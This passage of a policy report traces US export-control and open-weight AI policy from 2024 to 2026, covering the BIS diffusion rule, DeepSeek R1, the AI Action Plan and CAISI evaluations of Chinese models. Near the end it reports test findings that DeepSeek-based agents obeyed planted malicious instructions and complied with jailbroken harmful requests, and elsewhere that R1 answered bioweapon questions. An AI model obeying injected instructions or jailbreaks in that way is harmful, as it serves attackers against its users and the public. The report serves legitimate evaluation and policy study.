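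The bill's ban could easily cover open weights, although its definition of technology does not mention them by name. Gupta and Reddie argued that if an American researcher published AI code and a Chinese institution downloaded it, the download would count as an export. The same reasoning applies to weights. A developer could try to block downloads from China, but anyone elsewhere could pass the files on, so the only safe course would be not to publish. The ban would hurt small companies and universities most, since they can least afford to screen users. It would also cover small models that add nothing to what Chinese developers already have, losing the benefits of publishing them without improving security.

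Other senators reacted differently to DeepSeek. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, called its open-source model "good news" because American companies could build on it. Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* reported that Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, questioned China's access to open-source software but conceded that "you're not gonna put the genie back in the bottle". Gupta and Reddie thought Hawley's bill was unlikely to pass without heavy changes, and it has not become law.

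## The January 2025 export rule and the release of DeepSeek R1

The ENFORCE Act expired on 3 January 2025. Ten days later, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used its existing powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to introduce the first American export controls on model weights. The controls covered only the most advanced closed-weight models. A week later, the Chinese company DeepSeek changed the argument over American open models by publishing the weights of R1, which rivaled OpenAI's o1.

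### Which models the rule covered

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) took legal effect on 13 January, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May because BIS wanted to give them time to study the rule and comment on it. Much of the rule concerns advanced chips, which would have needed an export licence for every destination unless an exception applied. The rule also added an entry for model weights, 4E091, to the list of controlled items.

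The new entry covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. According to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, BIS considered training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. In a paper for CSIS, Harithas (2025) put the threshold at about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, Gemini 1 Ultra and Claude 3 Opus, so BIS was mainly preparing for the next generation of models.

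Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes three tiers of countries that determined where companies could send the controlled weights. The first tier was the United States and its closest allies. Companies could not export the weights to the third tier, which included China. Elsewhere outside the first tier, only companies with headquarters in a first-tier country could store the weights, and only in data centers that met strict standards for cybersecurity, physical security, staff and supply chains.

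BIS justified these limits partly by military risk, citing a 2024 assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that AI models could enable advanced military and intelligence applications, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, and support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. Six months earlier, NTIA, which is also part of the Commerce Department, had called the marginal risk to military research from open weights unknown. The two statements are compatible because the intelligence assessment covered the risks of AI in general, not the additional risk from open weights.

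### Why BIS left open weights out

The rule did not apply to any model whose developer had published the weights. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an accompanying fact sheet, said the rule did not "in any way inhibit the publication" of open weights.

BIS reasoned that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence currently outweighed the risks. This was a stronger claim than NTIA had made, because NTIA thought the evidence did not show whether the benefits or the risks were greater. The word "currently" left BIS free to change its position.

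The claim is hard to reconcile with another passage in the rule, where BIS attributes the benefits of powerful models to their use by "validated entities operating under secure conditions". Anyone can download published weights, and nobody checks the security of their computers. But this tension had little practical importance in January 2025, because the leading open models were still below the threshold. Meta trained its largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold.

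The exemption for open weights would have mattered more once a developer wanted to publish a model above the threshold. The developer could not have stored the weights with an Indian cloud company, because India was in the second tier, but it could have posted them on Hugging Face for anyone to download, including the PLA. Few companies would give away an expensive model just to avoid a licence, but those that publish for other reasons, as Meta did, would have been exempt.

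### How the strongest open model moved the threshold

BIS also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the strongest open-weight model. It reasoned that someone who wants AI for harmful purposes has no incentive to obtain a weaker closed model illegally when a stronger open-weight model is available for free. This reasoning resembles NTIA's marginal-risk test, but BIS applied it to closed models.

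The rule's effective threshold could rise but not fall below 10^26 operations. If an American company trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and kept it private, the rule would at first control its weights. That control would end once another developer published the weights of a stronger model. BIS's reasoning applies equally if the stronger model is Chinese, so a release by DeepSeek or Alibaba could have ended US controls on American closed models.

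The new entry also exempted private models fine-tuned from published ones, as long as the extra training took no more than 10^25 operations or 10 percent of the operations used in the original training, whichever was higher. This limit is generous, since fine-tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of the original computing.

### Published technology in export law

BIS was following the long-standing principle that the Export Administration Regulations generally do not apply to published unclassified technology or software. Material counts as published when it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Journal articles, talks at open conferences and files on public websites can all qualify. The principle is partly practical, since a licence requirement cannot keep foreigners from reading a book that is already in libraries. It also protects scientific exchange and free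 speech.

BIS can make exceptions, though. It has kept some encryption software under the regulations even after publication. Since 2020 it has also controlled certain files posted online that a machine tool or 3D printer can use directly to make a gun. Officials could try to write a similar exception for weights, which are also files for machines to run rather than for people to read. The comparison is imperfect because the gun files have one narrow purpose, while a language model has thousands of harmless uses.

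A court might still object. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. The principle therefore explains why BIS does not normally regulate open weights, but does not prove that the government never could.

In 2024, civil-liberties groups had doubted that the exemption would protect models like Llama, whose licences limit their use. The White House's promise suggests that the Biden administration did not intend to exploit this ambiguity.

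### What export controls can still reach

In September 2026 the lawyer Joe Khawam returned to the problem in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026). Khawam starts from the fact that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. He argues that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints", meaning places where a company or an official can still stop something from passing.

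The government has already tried to control several such points:

- **Unpublished weights.** The 2025 rule covered private transfers of the most advanced ones.
- **Chips.** The existing controls limit the hardware available both for training models and for running them.
- **Rented computing.** BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* told cloud companies to treat it as a warning sign if certain foreign-owned customers wanted help training a model that the new entry would cover.
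- **Access to hosted models.** In June 2026, as Khawam recounts, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to two of its closed models.

None of these would stop a PLA laboratory from downloading a small model that is already public and running it on a few graphics cards. Officials could prevent the download only by acting before the developer publishes the model.

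### The rescission of the rule

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS under the new administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. Its main reasons were that the requirements would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies, and that the tiers would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Neither reason concerned open weights, which the rule did not restrict.

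Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* noted that BIS planned to issue a formal notice of rescission and a replacement rule, but gave no timeline for the replacement or description of its contents. BIS (2025) had received 67 public comments on the original rule. On the day it announced the rescission, it issued guidance on Huawei's chips and on the use of advanced chips to train AI models. The administration was therefore dropping the controls on weights while continuing to treat chips as a security matter.

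No company ever had to comply with the controls, so there is no evidence on whether they would have kept closed weights out of China. The exemption for open weights also had no practical effect, but it shows that an administration willing to restrict closed weights worldwide chose not to restrict published ones.

### How R1 changed the argument

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 under a licence that lets people use and modify it freely. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. It came about four months after o1, so policymakers had less than half as long to respond as Biden had given NTIA for its study.

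R1 also exposed a weakness in the computing threshold. DeepSeek built it by further training its V3 model, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. That gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Training R1's base model took about a thirtieth of the compute set as the rule's threshold, and the further training for R1 probably added little. The rule would not have covered R1 even if an American company had developed it and kept it closed. Training compute is still a rough guide to what a model can do, but a threshold fixed in 2025 would soon become less accurate if developers kept finding ways to get more from each operation.

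The larger effect was on NTIA's assumption that American open models led those of rivals. While American models led, withholding the next one could deny China something it could not get elsewhere. After R1, a PLA laboratory that could not get a new Llama model had a strong alternative in its own language, from a company under its own government's authority. Chinese military researchers had objected to LLaMA because an American company controlled it, and that objection did not apply to R1.

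Later developments support the same conclusion, so it does not rest on one model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. It adds that DeepSeek then narrowed the gap, while Meta's Llama 4 fell short of expectations. Stanford HAI found that Chinese models seemed to have caught up with foreign rivals, or even overtaken them, in capability and adoption. It also found that a wide range of Chinese developers had contributed to this progress, which makes it harder for the United States to hold back Chinese open models by acting against one company.

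This weakens the case for restricting ordinary American releases and makes it less likely that a future release will be far enough ahead of Chinese models for a restriction to matter.

### Dependence on Chinese models

NTIA had hoped that foreign adoption of American open models would spread American influence. R1 raised the possibility that adoption of Chinese models would spread Chinese influence, including inside the United States. An August 2026 article in Just Security makes this argument. It argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will build on open models because they cannot afford to build leading models themselves, and many cannot rely entirely on expensive closed services. It concludes that if the United States shut down its own open-weight development, China would probably not slow down and more of the world would use Chinese models.

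A September 2026 article in Lawfare likewise treats dependence on Chinese open models as a separate strategic concern. It accepts that bioweapons, cyberattacks, censorship and data flowing to Beijing are real risks, but does not consider them the largest problem.

Dependence on Chinese open-weight models differs from dependence on Chinese minerals because Beijing cannot switch off a model that an American hospital has already downloaded. The hospital would still rely on Chinese developers for better versions, and it might not find biases or hidden flaws in the weights. These are serious reasons to want good American alternatives, though less urgent than a threat to cut off supply.

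The concern about dependence also gives the government a reason to promote American open models, beyond just leaving them alone. Another article in Just Security opposes broad export controls on open models because developers would have to screen their users, but it also warns that treating open AI as a form of national power could encourage a reckless arms race. It argues for judging each model separately and points out that a country gains little strategic advantage from models that are unreliable in critical moments.

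### The Select Committee's DeepSeek report

Congress responded to DeepSeek mainly as a threat to be contained. On 16 April 2025 John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the leaders of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, released an investigative report titled *DeepSeek Unmasked*. They described the company as "a serious national security threat" in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025). As HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report* recounts, the committee began with an estimate that the American lead in AI was probably closer to three months than the often-cited 18. Its main findings were that:

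- DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government has designated as a Chinese military company;
- it covertly shapes its answers to match Communist Party propaganda, as Chinese law requires;
- it very likely used unlawful distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, to copy American systems;
- it uses Nvidia chips that are under American export controls.

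The House Select Committee on the CCP wrote in a later newsletter, *The Select* (2025), that DeepSeek had acquired the chips through shell companies and other intermediaries. It added that Chinese military research institutes had used DeepSeek's tools to generate code, write in foreign languages and develop models with possible uses in cyber warfare and surveillance.

The Republican announcement of the committee's report on DeepSeek stated as fact that the company had trained on unlawfully obtained material. The Democratic announcement, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), said this was likely, which is closer to the report's wording. Distillation is hard to prove from outside because a model can also pick up another model's phrases from text that users have posted online.

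The chip finding is also more complicated than the newsletter suggests. DeepSeek reported training V3 on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed to comply with the 2022 export controls. Nvidia could legally sell it in China until the Commerce Department tightened the rules in October 2023. DeepSeek may also have used smuggled chips, but if its account of V3 is right, it obtained its most important hardware legally, through a gap in the rules.

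Most of these findings have little to do with the risks of publishing weights. The data finding concerns DeepSeek's app and website, and someone who runs R1 on their own computer sends nothing to DeepSeek. Political bias does remain in the downloaded weights, although users can try to reduce it through fine-tuning. The alleged distillation involved closed American models, and the chip finding would matter just as much if DeepSeek had kept R1 closed.

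The committee recommended expanding export controls, enforcing them better, and preparing for "strategic surprise related to advanced AI", according to PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*. It also wanted new restrictions on exporting AI models to China, according to SiliconANGLE's *China’s DeepSeek labeled national security threat in bipartisan House committee report* (2025). These recommendations continued the push for wider controls that Moolenaar and McCaul had made after the Llama papers. But the report's evidence supports the chip recommendations much better than it would support a limit on publishing American weights.

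The government's immediate action also concerned chips. The Commerce Department imposed new restrictions on AI chip exports as the report came out, according to Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025). Huot-Marchand's *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* (2025) reports that the committee opened an investigation of Nvidia.

### Whether American openness helped DeepSeek

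R1 can also support the case against open models. On this view, China caught up partly because American companies shared too much and Washington controlled chips too loosely, so the United States should limit sharing and tighten chip controls. CSET similarly warns that open models may help adversaries keep pace in some areas of AI research.

DeepSeek's own publications provide some evidence for this. The company wrote that the detailed design of its first large language model largely followed Meta's LLaMA. It also fine-tuned Llama models to make some of the smaller versions of R1 that it released. But it trained V3, the model underlying R1 itself, from scratch, and had changed the design considerably by then. American openness probably saved the company time at the beginning, though nobody has shown how much.

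The argument about chips is stronger. If the 2022 rules had covered the H800, DeepSeek would have had to train V3 on worse or fewer chips, or obtain the hardware illegally. The existing controls seem to have hurt the company. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Stanford HAI found that Chinese developers prioritize models that need little computing, as one would expect from companies short of chips. Scarcity may have pushed DeepSeek to become more efficient, but more chips would not necessarily have made its models worse.

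Both readings of R1 could be right, because one is about how China caught up and the other is about what a restriction would achieve now. Even if Llama gave DeepSeek a valuable start in 2023, withholding a similar American model in 2025 would not have erased what DeepSeek had learned. Chips are different because China needs new supplies of them for each generation of models.

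## How the 2025 AI Action Plan came to endorse open models

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office and revoked Executive Order 14110. Six months later the White House published an AI Action Plan that calls for the United States to have leading open models and attributes "geostrategic value" to them. The plan does not discuss how much open weights add to the risk from foreign military research, which NTIA had called unknown.

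### From the old order to a new plan

Trump signed Executive Order 14179 on 23 January, making it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security (Federal Register, 2025). The order gave the president's advisers on science, AI and national security 180 days to write an action plan. It also required officials to review policies that stemmed from Biden's order and to suspend or revise any that conflicted with the new one, according to the summary in AGORA's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

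The revocation made NTIA's advice harder to follow, though it did not change NTIA's findings. NTIA had expected its monitoring to rely partly on test results that Biden's order required some developers to report, and that requirement ended with the order.

Biden had also asked for an assessment of the risks and benefits of open-weight models, with policy options, whereas Trump asked how the United States could stay ahead in AI generally. Advisers could answer Trump's question without estimating what a rival military gains from American model weights, although national security was one of the three stated purposes of Trump's order.

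### What companies and analysts asked for

On 6 February, the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) sought public comments by 15 March on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). NTIA's 2024 consultation had covered only open weights. In the new request, open-source development was one of several topics, including chips, data centers and energy, according to the American standards body ANSI (2025).

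OSTP received more than 10,000 comments and published them in April. Many companies, research bodies and other organizations praised open-source AI, according to Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025). Stanford HAI (2025) put open innovation first among its four priorities, calling it a strategic advantage for American competitiveness. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in 2023, wanted the government to prioritize open models in its own work.

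Meta argued in its submission that export controls on open models would take the United States out of the race with China and let companies like DeepSeek "set the AI standard on which the world builds". Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, a newsletter article from the days after the deadline, quotes the submission and notes that it did not mention the Chinese military work with Llama, which was the best-known case against open release.

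Lehane (2025), writing for OpenAI, called the choice between open and closed models a false one and said the country needed both. He wanted to keep the three tiers of Biden's export rule but move more countries into the first. China and its few close partners would stay in the third, without access to what he called democratic AI systems. He also wanted open models to be readily available to developers in friendly countries. These two goals are hard to combine because developers in China can also download published weights. On weights, Lehane wrote only that controls, "if any", should balance protecting American intellectual property against spreading American models ahead of Chinese ones, and he did not include military use in that balance.

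Anthropic's submission, also quoted by Platformer, reported that R1 had answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner was plainly malicious. Anthropic did not think R1 itself had dangerous capabilities, but it wanted the government to be able to test future models, foreign or American, quickly once they were released on the open internet.

The Institute for Progress (2025), an innovation policy think tank, made the clearest attempt to combine support for open models with limits on adversaries. It wrote that models with "highly offense-favored capabilities", in areas like cybersecurity and biotechnology, would have to be kept from adversaries. It wanted the government to support the open release of all other models, with free hosting on public computers and cash prizes open only to Americans. One prize would reward a reliable general-purpose model that was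 proven to have no back doors and had little potential for misuse, such as "military use by adversaries", even after release.

That prize would be very hard to win. The institute itself wrote that nobody has a reliable way to detect back doors. And an army wants a model to summarize reports, compare plans and write software, as ordinary customers do, so a general-purpose model that was useless to the PLA would probably be useless to most businesses.

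*The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (Chilukuri, Depp et al., 2025) recommended a policy close to NTIA's. Its eight authors work on security at CNAS, and one of them, Caleb Withers, had disputed NTIA's list of benefits a year earlier. They wanted the government to keep assessing the risks of open weights and to be able to protect highly sensitive capabilities "if they do materialize". They also wanted a way to strip censorship out of Chinese open models quickly so that Americans could use them.

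The White House could therefore choose between Meta's position that export controls should not apply to open models and the position of security-minded think tanks, which supported openness except for the most dangerous capabilities.

### Why the plan favors open models

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. CSET lists its authors as Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP; David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State and acting national security adviser. They argue in the introduction that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap "broad economic and military benefits".

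The section "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI" is short. In AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a plain-text copy in an online collection of AI policies, it consists of eight sentences of reasoning and five recommended actions. The White House gives three practical reasons for valuing open models:

- Start-ups can use them flexibly without depending on the provider of a closed model.
- Many businesses and governments have sensitive data that they cannot send to such a provider.
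- Academic researchers often need a model's weights and training data to do rigorous experiments.

All three reasons are sound, and NTIA had made similar points. The one about sensitive data applies as much to a Chinese ministry as to an American hospital, though, and the White House writes in the section's first sentence that "anyone in the world" can download these models. The one about research supports more openness than most companies offer, because a developer that publishes weights but keeps its training data private gives scientists only part of what they need. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who reviewed the section line by line in his newsletter Interconnects, was most interested in the research argument because he thought it would have the largest long-term effect on the pace of progress.

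The AI Action Plan makes its strategic argument for open models in three sentences. It says that the United States needs "leading open models founded on American values". It adds that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research, and that they therefore "also have geostrategic value".

The claim is limited to what "could" happen in "some areas", but the White House attached no note to it and did not explain how a standard leads to power. The introduction suggests that whoever sets the standards gets the economic and military benefits. Clegg had made a similar argument for Meta, with the same weakness. The Institute for Progress had warned in its submission that most users can switch models easily, so it would be hard to lock the world into American ones. It expected governments and operators of critical infrastructure to be the exception, because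 they buy slowly and tend to stay with their first choice. In the month before it wrote, people had downloaded Meta's models about 30 million times and DeepSeek's about 15 million times from Hugging Face. Meta still led, but DeepSeek had become a serious alternative very quickly, as one would expect if switching is easy.

The phrase about American values has a similar problem, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune a model to express other values, as Chilukuri and colleagues hoped to do with Chinese models. A model's original values are more likely to last when people use it without modifying it.

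The White House wrote in the plan that whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer", while the government should create "a supportive environment" for open models. This policy statement creates no legal right, and it would not stop Congress or the Commerce Department from restricting releases. Leaving the choice to developers also means that the government will not make anyone publish, so the plan's aim of leading American open models depends on companies that may prefer to keep their best models closed and charge for them.

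### The five recommended actions

To create the supportive environment, the White House recommended that the government:

1. help to build a financial market for computing power, so that start-ups and academics need not sign long contracts with the largest cloud companies;
2. work with technology companies to give researchers more access to computing, models, data and software through the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR);
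3. lay the foundations for a permanent organization to run that resource;
4. publish a new national strategic plan for AI research and development;
5. have NTIA bring companies and other interested parties together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models.

The first action is modeled on commodity markets. On a spot market, a university could buy two weeks of computing for immediate use at the current price. On a forward market, it could agree today on the price of next spring's training run, as airlines do with fuel. This might lower the cost of training a small model, but it would do much less for a leading one, whose developer needs huge numbers of chips for months and would probably sign a long contract anyway.

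Only the fifth action is specifically about open models. The others would help anyone short of computing power or research money, including a start-up that keeps its weights private. None of the five addresses the security of open weights or funds an American company to train and publish a leading model, and the White House left the institute's proposal for prizes out of this section.

In 2024, NTIA had also named the NAIRR as a promising way to support openness, but the agency's own job has since changed. Biden had asked it to consider whether the government should restrict open weights, and the Action Plan asks it to help small businesses use them.

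### What the rest of the plan does about adversaries

No part of the Action Plan assesses what foreign armed forces gain from American open weights, though several parts come close and could easily be mistaken for such an assessment.

The White House wanted CAISI to work with developers to evaluate the most advanced models for national-security risks, such as cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It reasoned that because America leads in AI, the risks in its best models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. NTIA had similarly used closed models to predict what open models would be able to do. An adversary can build a similar model, steal one or download one, but the White House did not mention downloads here. It also did not say what should happen if CAISI finds a dangerous capability in a model whose developer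 is about to publish the weights.

Two other recommendations deal with Chinese models. CAISI is to check them for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. It is also to look for back doors and other malicious behavior in adversaries' AI systems, and to assess how widely Americans use them. These evaluations would provide only indirect evidence about the PLA's use of American software, by showing how good its Chinese alternatives are.

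The plan comes closest to the question in its section on AI adoption, where the White House told the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence to compare regularly how far American, competing and adversary national-security establishments have adopted AI tools. Such a comparison could well reveal that a PLA unit uses Llama. But its stated purpose is to help the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies adjust their own use of AI, and the instruction does not require anyone to determine where the foreign tools come from or how much better they are than the alternatives.

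The White House argued for keeping advanced chips from adversaries on national-security grounds, writing that advanced computing enables "novel military capabilities". It recommended using location checks to detect chips in countries of concern, watching more closely for diversion, and controlling the parts of chip-making machines as well as the complete machines. It suggested responding to allies that sell China what America withholds with tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American licensing to some goods made abroad with American technology.

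The White House promoted both open weights and tighter chip controls in the AI Action Plan, but did not discuss the conflict between them that NTIA had pointed out. It also wrote that the country must prevent adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment", a description that also fits an adversary downloading an expensive American model.

The two policies can be reconciled, because after R1 withholding American weights would deny the PLA little, while chips remained scarce in China. But the White House did not make this argument, and it fits badly with the plan's aim of making American open models the best in the world again. If the plan succeeds, the next release will once more give the PLA something it cannot get from DeepSeek, a problem the plan does not address.

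The AI Action Plan leaves some room for controls. It recommends that the United States and groups of allies adopt controls on "the AI tech stack", which elsewhere in the plan includes models. It also says that the government must balance the spread of cutting-edge AI against national-security concerns. But the action it recommends for this is to help companies protect themselves from hackers and disloyal employees, which matters for closed weights and hardly at all for published ones.

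### The plan beside the NTIA report

| Point | NTIA report (July 2024) | AI Action Plan (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary access | Countries of concern could use American weights for military and intelligence work; the added risk is unknown | Not discussed for open weights; the plan seeks to deny adversaries chips |
| Innovation | Openness helps American researchers and small firms, but also developers in countries of concern | Openness helps start-ups, organizations with sensitive data and researchers |
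| Benefit to allies | A shared open ecosystem would deepen ties and help spread democratic norms | Open models could become global standards; allies should buy American AI |
| Evidence required | "Significant evidence of risk" before a restriction, and continued collection of evidence | None specified, for promoting open models or for restricting them |
| Conditions for restriction | Marginal risks substantially outweigh marginal benefits | None stated; release is "fundamentally up to the developer" |

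The comparison is slightly unfair to the White House, because its plan covered all of AI and gave open models a fraction of a page, while NTIA wrote about fifty pages on them. A statement that short cannot go through the evidence, but it could have included a sentence on foreign military use, or an exception like the one the Institute for Progress put at the start of its own section on open models.

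In 2024, NTIA advised against restricting open-weight models, but only "at this time". It had also considered a policy called "accept or promote openness", which was very similar to the one in the Action Plan, but objected that encouraging openness "may well exacerbate many of the risks" its report described.

A year later, the White House treated strong American open models as an aim in themselves. The Action Plan kept monitoring, since CAISI's tests would continue to produce evidence about dangerous capabilities, but it no longer connected that evidence to a decision about open weights. An official who found that a new open model greatly helped the PLA would have had a procedure to follow under NTIA's advice, though an incomplete one, but the Action Plan provides none.

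The two documents also differ on how open models affect American technological leadership. NTIA warned that publishing some weights could undermine it by giving adversaries access to cutting-edge models, while the White House expected open models to strengthen it by spreading American technology. Both effects are possible, and which is larger probably depends on the model. Releasing a small model for business use mostly spreads American technology, but releasing one that can break into well-defended networks helps adversaries much more. Officials using NTIA's approach could in principle distinguish these cases, while the Action Plan's section on open models treats them alike.

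The White House cited no new evidence against NTIA's concerns. The main event between the two documents was the release of R1, which changed what a restriction could achieve but did not show how much the PLA gains from American models. Without evidence on that question, promoting open models is a strategic bet that may turn out well.

### Support, unease and a view from abroad

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, welcomed the new policy in *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*. It wrote that open models were now "national security imperatives" and no longer just a subject of debate. This was a stronger claim than the White House's, which was only that open models had some geostrategic value. R Street liked that the plan made the government a facilitator and left release decisions to developers. It discussed the plan's measures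 against cyberattacks and bioweapons at length but did not consider that the same open models would be available to foreign armies.

Some officials were apparently less comfortable with open models. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025), published two days after the plan, called the support for them unexpected and reported that members of the administration were concerned that China was benefiting from knowledge the United States shared. Semafor named nobody and gave the concern only part of a sentence, so this is thin evidence of a real dispute, but it does suggest that the administration knew of the concern that the plan left out. Semafor also recalled the criticism of Meta over Llama and wrote that American start-ups' use of DeepSeek's model had disturbed US officials. Officials who disliked open release would still have had a reason to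 support American open models if they worried about dependence on Chinese ones.

*Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025), from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, was more critical of the plan's approach to allies. It focused on the export programme, under which groups of American companies would sell "full-stack" packages of hardware, models, software, applications and standards. The White House had written that if America did not meet other countries' demand, they would turn to its rivals. Chatham House saw this as treating the rest of the world as a market and tying partners to American suppliers, much as offices came to depend on Microsoft's software.

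It was more hopeful about open models, arguing that countries like the United Kingdom could build on them without upsetting Washington. It overstated how new they were, claiming that American companies had until then kept their technology closed, when Meta had been publishing Llama weights for two years. But it identified a real tension between sharing open models and selling allies the full package. An ally that buys the package becomes a long-term customer, while one that downloads an American open model can alter it and run it on its own computers without owing an American supplier anything. NTIA had hoped that open models would make allies partners in a shared ecosystem. The Action Plan supports open models too, but its section on exports to allies does not mention them, and most of the money in a package would presumably come from chips and services.

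### What the government has done since

Trump signed executive orders related to the plan on the day of its release, FedScoop reported. One of them, Executive Order 14320, requires the Commerce Department to ask companies to propose export packages. On 28 October 2025 the department opened a consultation on how to write that request, with comments due by 28 November (Federal Register, 2025). It asked what the packages should contain, who should join the consortia, which foreign markets to pursue and how national-security regulations should apply. If a package includes an open model, export rules can still cover its chips, but they will have little effect on weights that anyone can already download.

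CAISI has tested Chinese open models, as the plan called for, and in 2026 the administration exempted American open models from its new federal review of advanced AI.

The House Science Committee (2026) prepared a charter for its 14 January 2026 hearing on the plan. The charter cites the bipartisan House task force of 2024, whose advice on open models was closer to NTIA's policy than to the White House's.

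American developers have published new weights since the plan came out, but it is hard to credit the plan for them. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, only weeks after the plan, so it must have trained them before the plan came out. It is also unclear whether the United States has secured the lead in open models that the plan called for. According to CNAS, cheap Chinese open models with strong coding skills, led by Kimi K3, had alarmed national-security officials by August 2026. Restricting Chinese models would not by itself produce American ones of the same quality, and the plan lets American companies decide whether to publish theirs.

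## What monitoring has measured since 2024

The government has done part of the monitoring that NTIA recommended. Since 2025, CAISI has tested a series of Chinese open-weight models and estimated how far they trail American models, which covers much of what NTIA meant by collecting evidence. The government has made far less progress on the next steps, which are comparing the evidence with thresholds and acting on it. Open models now follow closed ones so quickly that a study as long as NTIA's would probably finish too late.

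### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute was preparing to test leading American models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that housed the institute, published its draft guidance on how developers should evaluate and reduce risks. After the institute became CAISI in 2025, competition with China took up more of its work, and the AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists its related tasks: to assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems, the state of international competition, and any security flaws or foreign influence in adversaries' models.

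NTIA mainly wanted to know what risks future open models would add, and the best open models in 2024 were American. CAISI has mostly measured how well Chinese open models perform compared with American models. Its results are still useful for the marginal-risk test, because that test's baseline includes Chinese models.

### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI published its first evaluation on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. NIST reported that:

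- the best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20 percent more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity;
- one American model cost 35 percent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance;
- agents running on the updated R1 were 12 times more likely than leading American models to obey malicious instructions that an attacker had planted;
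- the updated R1 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusals), against 8 percent for the American models;
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took the results as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI's next evaluation, in December 2025, still supported that view. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was only a modest improvement on V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40 percent of the tasks in Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, while GPT-5 solved 73.5 percent.

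The 2026 evaluations were less favorable to the United States. In May, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and judged it to be about eight months behind the American frontier. V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs, which reversed the earlier finding on cost. In July, CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, had released the model on 16 June. CAISI considered it probably the most capable open-weight model at that time, similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and in cyber capability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026.

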